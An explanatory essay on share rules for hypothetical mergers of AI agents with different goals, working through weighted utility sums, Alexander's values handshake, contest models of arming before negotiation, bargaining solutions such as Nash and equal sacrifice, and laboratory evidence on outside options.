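# Merger share rules that do not reward gathering resources before the negotiation

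## How AI systems might merge, and why shares based on power reward gathering resources first

In a merger of AI systems, two or more agents with different goals hand their resources to a single agent, or rewrite themselves as one, and the resulting agent pursues a mix of their goals. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008 as an alternative to war, trade or a division of territory. Any merger needs a share rule, a procedure that uses facts about the parties to decide how much each party's goals will count. Under the best-known proposal, the stronger party's goals count for more. A party that expects such a rule has a reason to build strength well before the merger, and the resources it uses on weapons, or on grabbing things before a rival can, are no longer available for its goals. The alternative is to settle the shares before anyone knows who will be powerful.

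### Utilities, weights and outside options

An agent's utility function assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An AI that cares only about paperclips might have a utility function that simply counts them. The simplest recipe for making one agent out of two is to multiply each utility function by a number, its weight, and add the results. The merged agent then maximises

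w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ are zero or more and sum to 1.

A theorem supports the recipe. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no alternative would give one party more without giving the other less, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two players who build a machine to act for both of them. If the machine can randomise between plans, a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when some pair of weights gives it the highest weighted sum.

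Suppose one agent wants paperclips, another wants thumbtacks, and together they hold two star systems. The iron-rich system can yield 80 paperclips or 40 thumbtacks, and the brass-rich system can yield 40 paperclips or 80 thumbtacks. If each agent takes half of each system, they get 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks. A merged agent that weights both goals equally would turn all the iron into paperclips and all the brass into thumbtacks, and get 80 of each. Any paperclip weight between one third and two thirds gives the same result, so a party's weight is not the same as the share of resources its goals receive. Above two thirds, the merged agent makes 120 paperclips and no thumbtacks.

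So the weights matter a great deal, and the mathematics does not determine them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) derives the weighted sum from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The paper also notes that parties who want a Pareto optimal compromise must all maximise the same weighted sum, but that the theorem does not determine which weights to use.

The choice of a point on the frontier usually depends on each party's outside option, which is what it would get if it refused the merger, whether by going its own way or by fighting. Bargaining theorists also call this the disagreement value, which *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) defines as the value a player gets when bargaining fails. A merger has to give every party at least its outside option, or that party will refuse. This requirement is called the participation constraint.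 Suppose the paperclip agent could seize both star systems in a war that would leave it with 90 paperclips. It will refuse a merger that makes only 80, so the thumbtack agent has to give up a quarter of the brass-rich system to get it to agree. Several standard formulas for choosing a point on the frontier, including the one John Nash proposed in 1950, measure each party's gain from its disagreement value, so the parties' relative power also affects which point they select.

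### Dai's merger and Alexander's handshake

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, because the people who run the combined firm have their own interests and must be monitored for as long as it exists. Dai observed that two AIs face the same choice, but merging has fewer drawbacks for them. They can build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has no private interests, so it does not need continued monitoring. Each parent only has to check once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed function,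 which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

If that is right, Dai wrote, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves might get the same benefit by each adopting the common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. This could fail when only two blocs remain, because there would be no third party left to verify it.

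Dai proposed that the new AI average the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. Critch later showed that when the beliefs differ, a Pareto optimal machine must instead judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and over time give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Constant weights are therefore adequate only when the parties have the same beliefs, which proposals for AI mergers tend to assume very capable systems will.

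Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that an AI whose safety features prevented it from merging would be at a competitive disadvantage. But the 2008 post mentions only "a weighted average" and does not explain where the weights come from.

In *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking April Fools' Day essay on theology, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) described the values handshake, a merger in which AI systems adopt a common mix of their goals instead of fighting or splitting territory. In his example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two meet. War is unattractive to both because either might lose everything, the winner might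 be too weakened to resist a third party, and a losing superintelligence might do something terrible as it loses. Fighting is also redundant because both can predict which would win. If both know that the paperclip AI would win with a probability of 60% and the thumbtack AI with 40%, they can rewrite themselves as a jointly designed successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

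Alexander thought this better than a treaty giving each AI half the universe, because the merged AI can use every resource for what it suits best, as with the iron and the brass, and presents a united front to outsiders. He wrote less about the share rule, under which the parents' values count "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)".

Alexander also counts the resources that go into military build-up instead of paperclips among the drawbacks of war. The handshake does not obviously prevent this waste, because the mix of values depends on each side's odds of victory, and those odds depend on what each side has built.

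### Counting a race that nobody runs

Commenters on a forum post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, debated how AIs might merge. One argued that sufficiently rational AIs never go to war, and that even a benevolent AI and a paperclip maximiser would merge at once to avoid an arms race and all other waste. Their combined utility function would be a "weighted sum, with weights determined by bargaining". As a rough guide to the terms, if a war to switch off the paperclip maximiser would destroy X resources, it is better to merge and spend X/2 on paperclips.

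A sceptic pointed out that a paperclip maximiser that expects a share based on its power gains by making itself harder to switch off. It builds defences or weapons, its rival has to respond, and the resulting arms race could turn into a war.

The defender of merging replied that the paperclip maximiser need not invest in anything. Both sides can foresee the race and everything it would use up, so they can account for it in the bargain without running it. If the paperclip maximiser has a button that would destroy half of what its rival values, the merged AI gives paperclips more priority, and nobody presses the button. Alexander had used the same idea in a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), in which a superintelligence is hopelessly outmatched by an older one. It works out that over thousands of years it could build an arsenal frightening enough to win a few concessions, so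 it opens negotiations immediately, based on the weapons it could build.

This is a good reply for parties who meet unarmed. If they agree on the facts and can bind themselves to a deal, they have no reason to spend resources on a race whose result both can calculate. But in Alexander's own example, the AIs come from Earth and Andromeda, and each has decided how much matter to turn into weapons long before they meet. A war when they met would start from the arsenals they already had, regardless of what a race from an even start would have produced. The better-armed AI therefore has the better outside option and can refuse any terms that ignore its lead. Each AI could foresee this while it was still alone, so each had a reason to arm before they met.

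The reply might hold if the weaker party could catch up after the meeting, with the same effort, before any fighting began. Starting early would then give little advantage. But it is hard to see why the stronger party would wait.

Economists who model conflict generally have the two sides arm before they negotiate. In *Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006), the two sides choose their arms, then each decides whether to fight or negotiate, and then they divide the prize. Skaperdas considers this order typical of real adversaries and assumes that they cannot make enforceable contracts about how much to arm.

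The forum commenters also objected that a weaker side might drag out the talks while it grows, or fake the size of its army. One cited the political scientist James Fearon, who traced wars between rational states to private information and the inability to commit. The defender of merging granted that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem and that "we know almost nothing about it".

### A contest for a prize of 100

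A small model shows how large the waste can be. Two parties will split a prize worth 100. Before they meet, each chooses an amount of arms, g₁ and g₂, at a cost of 1 per unit. The arms produce nothing; they only affect the split, which is proportional to them. Party 1 therefore ends up with

100 × g₁ / (g₁ + g₂) − g₁

and party 2 with the same expression, with g₁ and g₂ swapped. If neither arms, suppose they take 50 each.

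That peaceful outcome does not last. Against an unarmed rival, a single unit of arms captures the entire prize, for a net gain of 99. The rival's best response to 1 unit is 9, which captures 90 and nets 81. The best response to 9 is 21, and the best response to 21 is just under 25. There the escalation stops, because the best response to 25 is 25:

| Party 1's arms, when party 2 holds 25 | Party 1's part of the prize | Net of the cost of arms |
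|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 24.4 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 30 | 54.5 | 24.5 |
| 40 | 61.5 | 21.5 |

Calculus gives the same answer. One more unit of arms raises party 1's part of the prize by about 100 × g₂ / (g₁ + g₂)², and party 1 keeps arming until that gain falls to 1, the amount of resources each unit of arms uses up. When both sides hold the same amount g, the gain is 100 / (4g), which equals 1 at g = 25. Each party then gets half the prize, as it would have with no arms at all, but has put 25 into arms and so nets 25 instead of 50. Together they have used up half of what there was to share. Neither can do better by disarming alone, since a party with no arms gets nothing.

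The exact fraction lost depends on how much an advantage in arms changes the split. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, raise each side's arms to a power m, between 0 and 1, before computing the split, and find that the two sides together lose a fraction m/2 of the prize. The example above has m = 1. With m = ½, each side would hold 12.5 units of arms, and together they would lose a quarter of the prize.

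*Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (Dickson et al., 2018) distinguishes two interpretations of the formula. Each side's arms can determine either its chance of winning everything or the size of its guaranteed share. Risk-neutral parties value the two equally in advance. A values handshake replaces the gamble with the guaranteed share, which avoids the war but leaves the parties with the same reason to arm. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, where the parties also produce the goods they contest, parties who expect to divide those goods according to their chances of winning arm exactly as much as parties who expect to fight.

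With a fixed prize, as in Skaperdas's model, parties who expect to settle can arm more than parties who expect a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, parties who expect a war hold 20 units of arms each, because there is less to win, while parties who expect to settle according to their odds of winning hold 25. The settlement still leaves each party better off, with 25 units instead of 20 after paying for arms, but only because it avoids the destruction.

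If the parties instead split the prize in half regardless of their arms, a unit of arms still costs 1 but no longer increases a side's share. In Skaperdas's model, neither side then arms, and each keeps 50. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a credible agreement to share equally would save both sides the entire cost of arming, but that this saving alone is not enough to bring the agreement about when no higher authority can enforce it.

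Four kinds of rule try to fix the shares before power is known. The parties can agree in advance on weights, set either as numbers or by a formula tied to the facts at a chosen date, so that later gains in strength do not change them. Under equal weights, every party's utility function is multiplied by the same number, however strong the party is. Behind a veil of ignorance, the parties agree on a split while none of them can tell who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sketches such a deal, in which the United States and China divide future resources while both are unsure which of them would otherwise dominate. In a windfall-style commitment, a party still in the race promises to give away part of the prize if it wins.

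## What it means for a rule not to reward accumulation

In Skaperdas's model, a fixed 70–30 split or a coin toss for the whole prize would remove the reason to arm, just as an equal split does. Other rules weaken that reason without removing it. Even a fixed split may fail if one party grows strong enough to do better by refusing it.

### Two definitions

Let r₁ and r₂ be the parties' holdings, meaning everything each has gathered by the time they set the shares, and let s₁(r₁, r₂) be the share that a rule gives party 1. The rule is accumulation-neutral if party 1's share never rises when its own holdings rise and party 2's stay the same,

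s₁(r₁′, r₂) ≤ s₁(r₁, r₂) whenever r₁′ > r₁

and if the same is true for party 2. The definition lets a share fall as holdings grow. A rule that penalised the larger party would therefore qualify, although it would give parties a reason to hide or destroy what they own.

Fixed weights do not guarantee neutrality. With equal weights, the merged agent with one iron-rich and one brass-rich star system makes 80 paperclips and 80 thumbtacks. If the paperclip agent had gathered a second iron-rich system before the merger, the merged agent would use all of that system for paperclips too, so two of the three systems would go to paperclips instead of one of two.

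A property weaker than neutrality is enough to stop parties from arming. A party gains nothing by accumulating if each addition to its holdings costs at least as much as it adds to its payout. Suppose each side gets 50, plus half a unit for every unit of arms it holds beyond its rival's. This rule is not neutral, because arms raise a side's payout. But if a unit of arms costs 1 and adds only ½, neither side buys any. If the cost fell below ½, both sides would start buying, whereas a neutral rule gives no reward for arms at any price.

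Even a small influence for arms can fail the weaker test. Skaperdas considers rules that mix an equal split with a split by the odds of winning, so that party 1's share is

γ × g₁ / (g₁ + g₂) + (1 − γ) × ½

where g₁ and g₂ are the two sides' arms and γ sets how much the odds matter. Each side ends up with arms worth γ/4 of the prize. With a prize of 100, that is still 12.5 units when γ is ½, and the arms disappear only when γ is 0, because against a nearly unarmed rival the first few units capture almost everything that depends on the odds. Skaperdas notes that γ can also stand for the probability, in both parties' minds, that the odds will decide the split. On that reading, two parties who are 80% sure of an equal split still hold 5 units of arms each.

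### Why a neutral rule cannot always be voluntary

These results assume that both sides always prefer settling to fighting. War destroys part of the prize, so some settlement is better for both, but an equal split may not be. Suppose the prize is 100 and war would destroy 20, so that the winner gets 80 and the loser nothing. A party that would win with probability p then has an outside option of 80p. (It has already paid for its arms, so their cost no longer affects the choice.) At even odds this option is worth 40, so the party prefers half the prize. But a party that is sure to win can get 80 by fighting, so it would refuse 50. To avoid war, the rule would have to raise its share to 80, which would reward the build-up.

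Choosing different fixed shares does not help. Under a neutral rule, a party's share never rises as the party grows. For the party to accept the rule however strong it becomes, its starting share must already match the best outside option it could ever build. In this example, that option is worth close to 80 to each party, but there is only 100 to divide. So no rule here is both fully neutral and always voluntary ex post, that is, once the parties know which of them is stronger.

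There is an exception when war would destroy half the prize or more. Even a certain winner would then get no more than 50, so an equal split would be both neutral and acceptable at every level of strength. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* reaches a related result for two sides that could trade with each other if they kept the peace. It finds that at least one way of dividing the resource supports peace with no arms when the gains from trade are large, but that every bargaining solution it considers leaves some arms in place when the gains are small. For a merger, the cost of war matters most when one side is far ahead, because that side is tempted to refuse. A war that one-sided may well destroy less than a war between equals.

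When war is cheaper than that, the parties have to make refusal impossible, which requires some form of enforcement, or let the shares bend.

### The most equal split that nobody refuses

Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, look for the most equal division that gives no group a reason to leave. They imagine people who value equality and choose a rule before any of them knows what resources they will have, but who act selfishly once they know. If the rule were simply equal division, then for some distributions of resources a group would do better by leaving, and the society would break up.

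Dutta and Ray compare divisions by the Lorenz criterion. One division is more equal than another if its poorest member gets at least as much, its poorest two together get at least as much, and so on, with a strict gain somewhere. Many pairs of divisions cannot be ranked this way, because one is better for the poorest member and the other is better for the poorest two together. They nevertheless prove that their rule picks at most one division. A group that leaves has to follow the same egalitarian rule among its own members, which limits the threats it can make.

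With three or more parties, there may be no most equal acceptable division. In one example, party 1 can produce 1 unit with either of two partners, the partners can produce nothing without it, and all three together still produce only 1. Party 1 could leave with either partner and take half, so it must get more than half to stay. But there is no smallest number above one half, so every acceptable division can be made slightly more equal. This is a technical problem, since parties who counted in some smallest unit could give party 1 the smallest share above half.

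For two parties the rule is simple. They split equally unless one party's outside option is worth more than half, in which case that party gets exactly its option and the other gets the rest. Most bargaining formulas are more generous to the strong. A common one gives each side its outside option and then splits the surplus, which here is the 20 that peace saves:

| Odds of winning | Outside option | Outside-option rule | Equal split of the surplus |
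|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 48 | 50 | 58 |
| 62.5% | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 70% | 56 | 56 | 66 |
| 80% | 64 | 64 | 74 |
| 90% | 72 | 72 | 82 |

A side with an 80% chance of winning gets 64 under the outside-option rule and 74 if the surplus is split equally. This side would reject any rule that gave it less than 64, so the outside-option rule stays as close to equal shares as possible. Under that rule, a lead earns nothing extra until the chance of winning passes 62.5%. Above that point, each further percentage point is worth 0.8 under both rules.

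### Why some arms remain

Under this rule, two parties would not stay unarmed at near even odds, because in the contest formula a single unit of arms beats an unarmed rival for certain. The party that buys it collects its outside option of 80 and nets 79 instead of 50.

This is partly an artefact of the formula, which unrealistically lets a party with one rifle conquer an unarmed planet. If winning a war took at least 30 units of arms, a party that armed against an unarmed rival would net at most 80 − 30 = 50, and unarmed peace could last. If it took fewer, something else would have to deter conquest.

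A modest level of arms on both sides can do this. Suppose each holds g. A party that stays there gets half the prize and nets 50 − g. A party that breaks out, building up to a total of a units while its rival stays at g, nets 80 × a / (a + g) − a. The best it can do is (√80 − √g)². When g is small, breaking out is better. The two are equal at g = 5:

(√80 − √5)² = 45 = 50 − 5

The best break-out against a party holding 5 units is to hold 15. This gives odds of 75%, an outside option of 60 and a net payoff of 45, so breaking out gains nothing. When both parties hold 5 units, they together use up a tenth of the prize. If they expected to split the surplus equally, they would hold 20 each and together use up two fifths.

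However, neither party wants to stay at 5. If party 2 holds 5, party 1 can cut its arms to 3 without raising party 2's odds above 62.5%. It still gets 50 and saves 2 units. If party 2 does the same, both hold 3, and a break-out is profitable again. A party that builds up to about 12.5 units against 3 has an 81% chance of winning and nets 52, compared with 47 for staying at 3. The parties would therefore have to agree on a level and monitor each other for cuts as well as build-ups, because a party that disarms too far tempts the other to attack.

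### Outside options in the laboratory

The outside-option rule also follows from a theory of how selfish people bargain. Two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks with every refusal. One of them could leave and collect a smaller amount elsewhere. If she expects to get more than that amount by staying, her partner can ignore her threat to leave. If she expects less, her partner has to match the amount but has no reason to offer more.

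In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested two predictions about how an outside option affects a bargain. The first is that the option has no effect unless its owner would otherwise leave. The second comes from the usual practice of treating the option as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula, which lets even a poor option improve its owner's deal. The first prediction performed well against the second.

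Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, later repeated the test in Oslo with more extreme options. This half of the study included 136 of their 264 students. Pairs bargained over 80 tokens. A student responding to an offer could leave with an option worth 20 or 60, and the partner then got nothing. Each refusal shrank both the sum and the options by 10%. Some students received their options at random, and others earned them in a ten-minute coding task.

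With this rate of shrinkage, the theory gives a responder 47% of the sum when neither side has a useful option. It predicts that an option of 20, a quarter of the sum, changes nothing and that an option of 60 brings exactly 75%. If responders instead got their option plus half of the rest, they would receive 62.5% with an option of 20 and 87.5% with an option of 60. When both students had an option of 20, responders averaged 48% with random options and 47% with earned ones. Responders with an option of 60 averaged between 70% and 75%.

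Other results fit less well. A proposer with an option worth 60 can turn down any poor counter-offer and leave, so a responder whose option is worth only 20 should have to settle for about 25%. These responders averaged 52% when options were assigned at random and 42% when students had earned them, so the stronger side took much less than it could have.

The responder also walked out in 26% of matches with random outside options and 41% of matches with earned ones, although in theory no responder should. This could be a serious problem in a merger, because a party that gets exactly its outside option loses nothing by refusing, so a small grievance or miscalculation is enough to end the deal. A practical version of the rule would have to give a strong party a little more than its outside option.

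Kahn and Munighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993) varied the options, the cost of delay, the risk of a breakdown and who moved first. The game-theoretic predictions largely failed, and players without an option demanded more than the theory allowed, though behaviour did shift in the predicted direction. In the Oslo study, students could not spend tokens to improve their options once bargaining had begun, so its results are evidence about how options affect a split but provide little evidence about whether the rule would discourage anyone from arming.

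### Useful investment

Building arms is coercive accumulation. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) describes guns as investments that use up resources and may strengthen a side's threat while shrinking what the two sides can achieve together. Productive accumulation adds resources the merged agent can use, such as energy, factories or knowledge. A rule that ignores all holdings discourages both kinds of accumulation.

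A party with a fixed share s keeps only s of each unit it adds to the total. Suppose a power plant would cost one party 60 to build before the merger and would add 100 to the common pool. The plant is worth building, but a party with a half share gets back 50 and loses 10, so it does not build. A project must return 1/s times its cost before the party will take it on, which is twice the cost with two equal parties and ten times with ten. A fixed share also encourages parties to use up resources before the merger. If the paperclip agent makes its iron into paperclips before the merger, it gets the full benefit, but it gets only half the benefit of any iron it puts in the pool.

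Economists call this the free-rider problem in teams, and *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that no way of dividing the output fully solves it. Suppose team members can see the total output but not each other's effort, and they divide all of the output among themselves. Effort is efficient when each member works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals the output it adds. A selfish member stops earlier, when that burden equals the increase in their own pay. The two stopping points coincide only if every member receives the whole of the last unit produced, which is impossible with more than one member because that unit can be handed out only once.

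This argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof for all rules. If output falls slightly short, nobody can tell who slacked, so every member must lose at least as much as they could have saved by causing the shortfall. With n members, total pay would have to fall by about n times the shortfall, but when members divide exactly what they produce, total pay falls only by the shortfall.

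The solution is not to divide all of the output among the members. Suppose two members can produce 100 if each puts in effort that costs 30. A contract could pay each of them 40 if output reaches 100 and nothing if it falls short. Both then work, and the remaining 20 goes to waste or to someone outside the team. Holmstrom assigns this role to an outsider who administers the scheme, and suggests that this gives firms whose owners and workers are partly separate an advantage over partnerships. Two merging AIs might have no such outsider. If output came to 95, both would rather divide it than destroy it, and if they foresee this, the threat of getting nothing does not work.

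The outside-option rule creates a different problem for a party whose option is already worth more than half the total. Suppose the side with an option of 64 designs equipment worth 10 that only the merged agent could use. The total rises from 100 to 110, but half of that is only 55, so the designer still gets 64 and the other side receives the entire gain. If the designer spends on arms instead, it gains 0.8 for each extra percentage point of odds. The weaker side, by contrast, keeps the full value of any such equipment it designs.

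This is an extreme case of hold-up, which Che and Sákovics define in *The Hold-up Problem* as a situation where a trading partner can capture part of the return on an investment specific to the relationship. Economists usually expect hold-up to cause too little investment. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics (2004) found that it doesn't have to if the parties are patient and can keep investing until they agree on terms. Their result depends on bargaining over those terms, so it is less clear that patience and continued investment would help parties who had fixed their shares in advance.

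Holmstrom's theorem applies when nobody can tell who contributed what. If merging AIs could verify each other's contributions, they could repay productive investments first and divide only the remainder by fixed shares. The party that built the power plant would get back its 60, the two would split the remaining 40, and building would be worthwhile. People do something like this, but inconsistently. In the other half of the Oslo study, Brekke and colleagues had each student bring 20 or 60 tokens to the sum, and the tokens were worth nothing outside it. When students had earned these tokens, larger contributors did better only if they made the offer. A responder who brought 20 to a proposer's 60 averaged 34% of the sum, compared with 49% when both brought 20, but a responder who brought 60 to a proposer's 20 averaged only 45%.

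Repaying investments also restores an incentive to arm, because many useful assets have military uses. A power plant can run a weapons factory, so a party that expects repayment can strengthen its outside option and have the pool repay it for doing so. It is also hard to decide how much credit a party should get for claiming territory. If one AI claims a star system that the other would have reached a year later, it has added only one year's use of that system to the total. A rule that credited it with the whole system would start a race to claim star systems.

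## Bargaining after power is known: how much each rule rewards arming

Suppose the parties fix nothing in advance. They arm, observe each other's arsenals, and then use a standard bargaining formula to set the terms of the merger. All the usual formulas give each party at least its outside option, so neither has a reason to walk out. This is an advantage over fixed shares, which may have to be enforced against a strong party that now dislikes them. The disadvantage is that the parties spend resources on arms beforehand, and how much they spend depends on the formula they expect to use.

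### Four ways to divide the gains

Let d₁ and d₂ be the parties' outside options, and v₁ and v₂ their payoffs from the deal. A party's ideal payoff, b₁ or b₂, is the most it could get from a deal that gives the other party at least its outside option.

Take the two star systems again. Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war with a probability of 70%, and the winner would take both systems undamaged, which is enough for 120 paperclips or 120 thumbtacks. The outside options are then worth 84 paperclips and 36 thumbtacks. A deal that left the thumbtack AI with exactly 36 would produce 102 paperclips, and a deal that left the paperclip AI with exactly 84 would produce 72 thumbtacks, so these are the ideal payoffs. Four well-known rules each pick a point on the Pareto frontier:

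| Rule | Condition | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | b₁ − v₁ = b₂ − v₂ | 90 | 60 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (v₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (v₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂) | 93 | 54 |
| Nash | (v₁ − d₁) × (v₂ − d₂) as large as possible | 93 | 54 |
| Split-the-surplus | v₁ − d₁ = v₂ − d₂ | 96 | 48 |

Under equal sacrifice, both parties fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount, here 12. Under split-the-surplus, both gain the same amount over their outside options, also 12. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, here one half. At even odds, all four rules would give 80 of each product, so the paperclip AI's military lead gains it 10 to 16 paperclips, depending on the rule.

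Theorists usually choose between these rules by their axioms. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that Nash's solution is the only one that is Pareto optimal, treats the parties symmetrically, does not depend on the units used to measure their utility, and does not change when outcomes that would not have been chosen become unavailable. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when the range of possible deals expands in its favour. Nash's solution fails this requirement. Split-the-surplus and equal sacrifice compare the parties' gains or losses directly, so they need an exchange rate between paperclips and thumbtacks, which the table assumes is one for one.

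*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to a bargaining advantage than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the latter. In this comparison, the advantage lies in the range of possible deals and both outside options are set to zero, so it does not show which solution rewards arming more.

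Whether a rule rewards arming depends on how it responds to the parties' outside options. Thomson showed in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) that under the best-known solutions, a party gets more when its own option improves and nothing else changes. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, lists the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and split-the-surplus solutions among those that never leave a party worse off when its option improves in this way. Equal sacrifice works the same way between two parties, because a better option for one lowers the other's ideal payoff. So none of the four rules is accumulation-neutral if arms improve a party's outside option.

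With three or more parties, the rules also differ in how one party's improved position affects the others. Bossert proved that under split-the-surplus, all the others lose equal amounts. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a bystander can gain, which could give it a reason to encourage someone else's build-up.

These formulas take the outside options as given. Nash dropped that assumption in 1953 with a threat game, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes. Each player chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the players then receive the Nash solution calculated from those choices. A player may choose an action that hurts itself if it hurts the other player enough to improve the settlement. Unlike arming, threats in Nash's game do not reduce what there is to share.

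### Guns or labour

Anbarci and colleagues added that cost. In their model, two parties each own some land securely and dispute a further tract. Each divides its human capital between guns and labour, and uses land and labour to produce butter. The parties cannot make enforceable contracts about guns. After both have chosen how much to arm, they can fight over the whole disputed tract, with odds that depend on their guns, or divide it by a rule that both knew when they chose.

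Each extra piece of land adds less butter than the last, so both parties prefer a guaranteed share of the tract to a gamble that would win them the same amount on average. They therefore always settle, and guns matter only by changing the terms of the settlement.

When the parties choose their own arms, one bargaining solution can be better than another for everyone. This is normally impossible with fixed outside options, since one party's gain is the other's loss. Anbarci and colleagues proved that two identical parties buy the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Identical parties get half the tract under all three rules, so both are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus. The proof leaves out Nash's solution, which is harder to handle algebraically, but in simulations that solution behaved much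 like Kalai–Smorodinsky.

A simple version of the model shows the size of the effect. Two parties dispute 100 units of land, and x units are worth 10√x to whoever holds them, so all the land is worth 100 and half of it is worth 70.7. Each unit of arms costs 1, and a party's odds equal its part of the total arms. The table also includes a rule that divides the land in proportion to the odds, as a values handshake might:

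| Rule | Land for a party with 70% odds | Arms each party buys | Each party's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 66.7 | 14.4 | 56.3 |
| Proportional to odds | 70.0 | 17.7 | 53.0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71.3 | 19.0 | 51.7 |
| Nash | 71.6 | 19.3 | 51.4 |
| Split-the-surplus | 77.1 | 25.0 | 45.7 |

Parties who expected to fight would also buy 25 units each, and would net only 25. With a binding equal split and no arms, each would net 70.7. So a better bargaining formula recovers some of the waste, but even equal sacrifice loses about a fifth of what the parties could have had. (The outside-option rule would still give each party half the land at 70% odds, because half the land is worth slightly more than a 70% chance of all of it.)

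Equal sacrifice does best because a party's stronger outside option helps it only by lowering the other party's ideal payoff. Suppose party 1's odds rise from 50% to 51%, which raises its outside option from 50 to 51. Under split-the-surplus, the whole increase counts in its favour. Under equal sacrifice, what matters is that party 1 now needs 26 units of land to match its outside option instead of 25, so the most party 2 could get falls from 75 units to 74. One unit matters little to a party with that much land, so party 2's ideal payoff falls by only about 0.6. Arming costs the same under every rule, so parties arm less under a rule that rewards it less.

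Anbarci and colleagues concluded that statements against threats reduce what everyone spends on arms if they help to maintain a custom of giving threats little weight in negotiations. This applies even to statements that may look hypocritical. Diplomats often condemn threats while their governments arm, and Article 9 of the Japanese constitution renounces both war and armed forces, though Japan has kept "self-defense" forces since the 1950s.

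It is less clear why a party that has already armed would respect the custom. With 70% odds, the paperclip AI gets 96 paperclips under split-the-surplus and 90 under equal sacrifice, so once it is ahead it would prefer to switch to split-the-surplus. The model assumes that both sides settle on a rule before arming and stick to it. An agreement to use equal sacrifice is therefore a weak form of advance commitment that fixes the formula but not the shares. It is easier to keep than an agreement on fixed shares, because the stronger party still does better than it would by fighting.

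The ranking of the rules has two other limits. The proof covers only identical parties. In simulations with unequal parties, the ranking failed only when the differences between them were large, but when they were large enough, no single rule was best for both parties. Neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever best for both.

The ranking also depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a unit of the prize is worth the same to both parties however much they already hold, and the prize is worth T in total. Then b₁ is T − d₂ and b₂ is T − d₁, and each party's largest possible gain is the same, T − d₁ − d₂. All four rules reduce to

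v₁ = (T + d₁ − d₂) / 2

If the prize is 100 and a war would destroy 20, both parties hold 20 units of arms whichever rule they expect to use, so a norm in favour of equal sacrifice would not reduce arming.

The four rules can give different answers even when neither AI has diminishing returns, as with an AI that simply counts paperclips. In the star systems example, each extra paperclip beyond 80 has to come from brass-rich material that makes thumbtacks more efficiently, so making it means giving up two thumbtacks. For AIs without diminishing returns, the choice of formula matters only when some resources suit one goal better than the other.

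### When each side needs the other

In Anbarci and colleagues' model, all three rules still lead to some arming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos found an exception in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, where peace also allows the two sides to trade. Each country starts with the same amount of a resource and turns some of it into guns, and the rest goes into a common pool. After a war, the winner takes the whole pool but has nobody to trade with. After a settlement, each country uses its part of the pool to make its own distinct good, and they trade. Consumers want a mix of both goods, so the gains from trade are larger when the goods are poor substitutes, meaning that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is low.

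The turning point is σ = 2, where half the pool with trade is worth exactly as much as the whole pool without it. If each country starts with 100 units, their equations give these results at that point:

| Expected outcome | Guns per country | Payoff per country |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 0 | 200 |
| Split-the-surplus, unarmed | 0 | 200 |
| Nash | 20 | 160 |
| Split-the-surplus, armed | 33 | 133 |
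| War | 50 | 50 |

Under equal sacrifice, neither country arms when σ is 2 or less. With gains from trade this large, a country that could dictate the division would still leave its partner a good part of the pool, because it wants something to buy. It would leave at least as much as an equally armed partner could expect from a war, so guns do not change either country's ideal payoff. The division under this rule depends only on those ideal payoffs.

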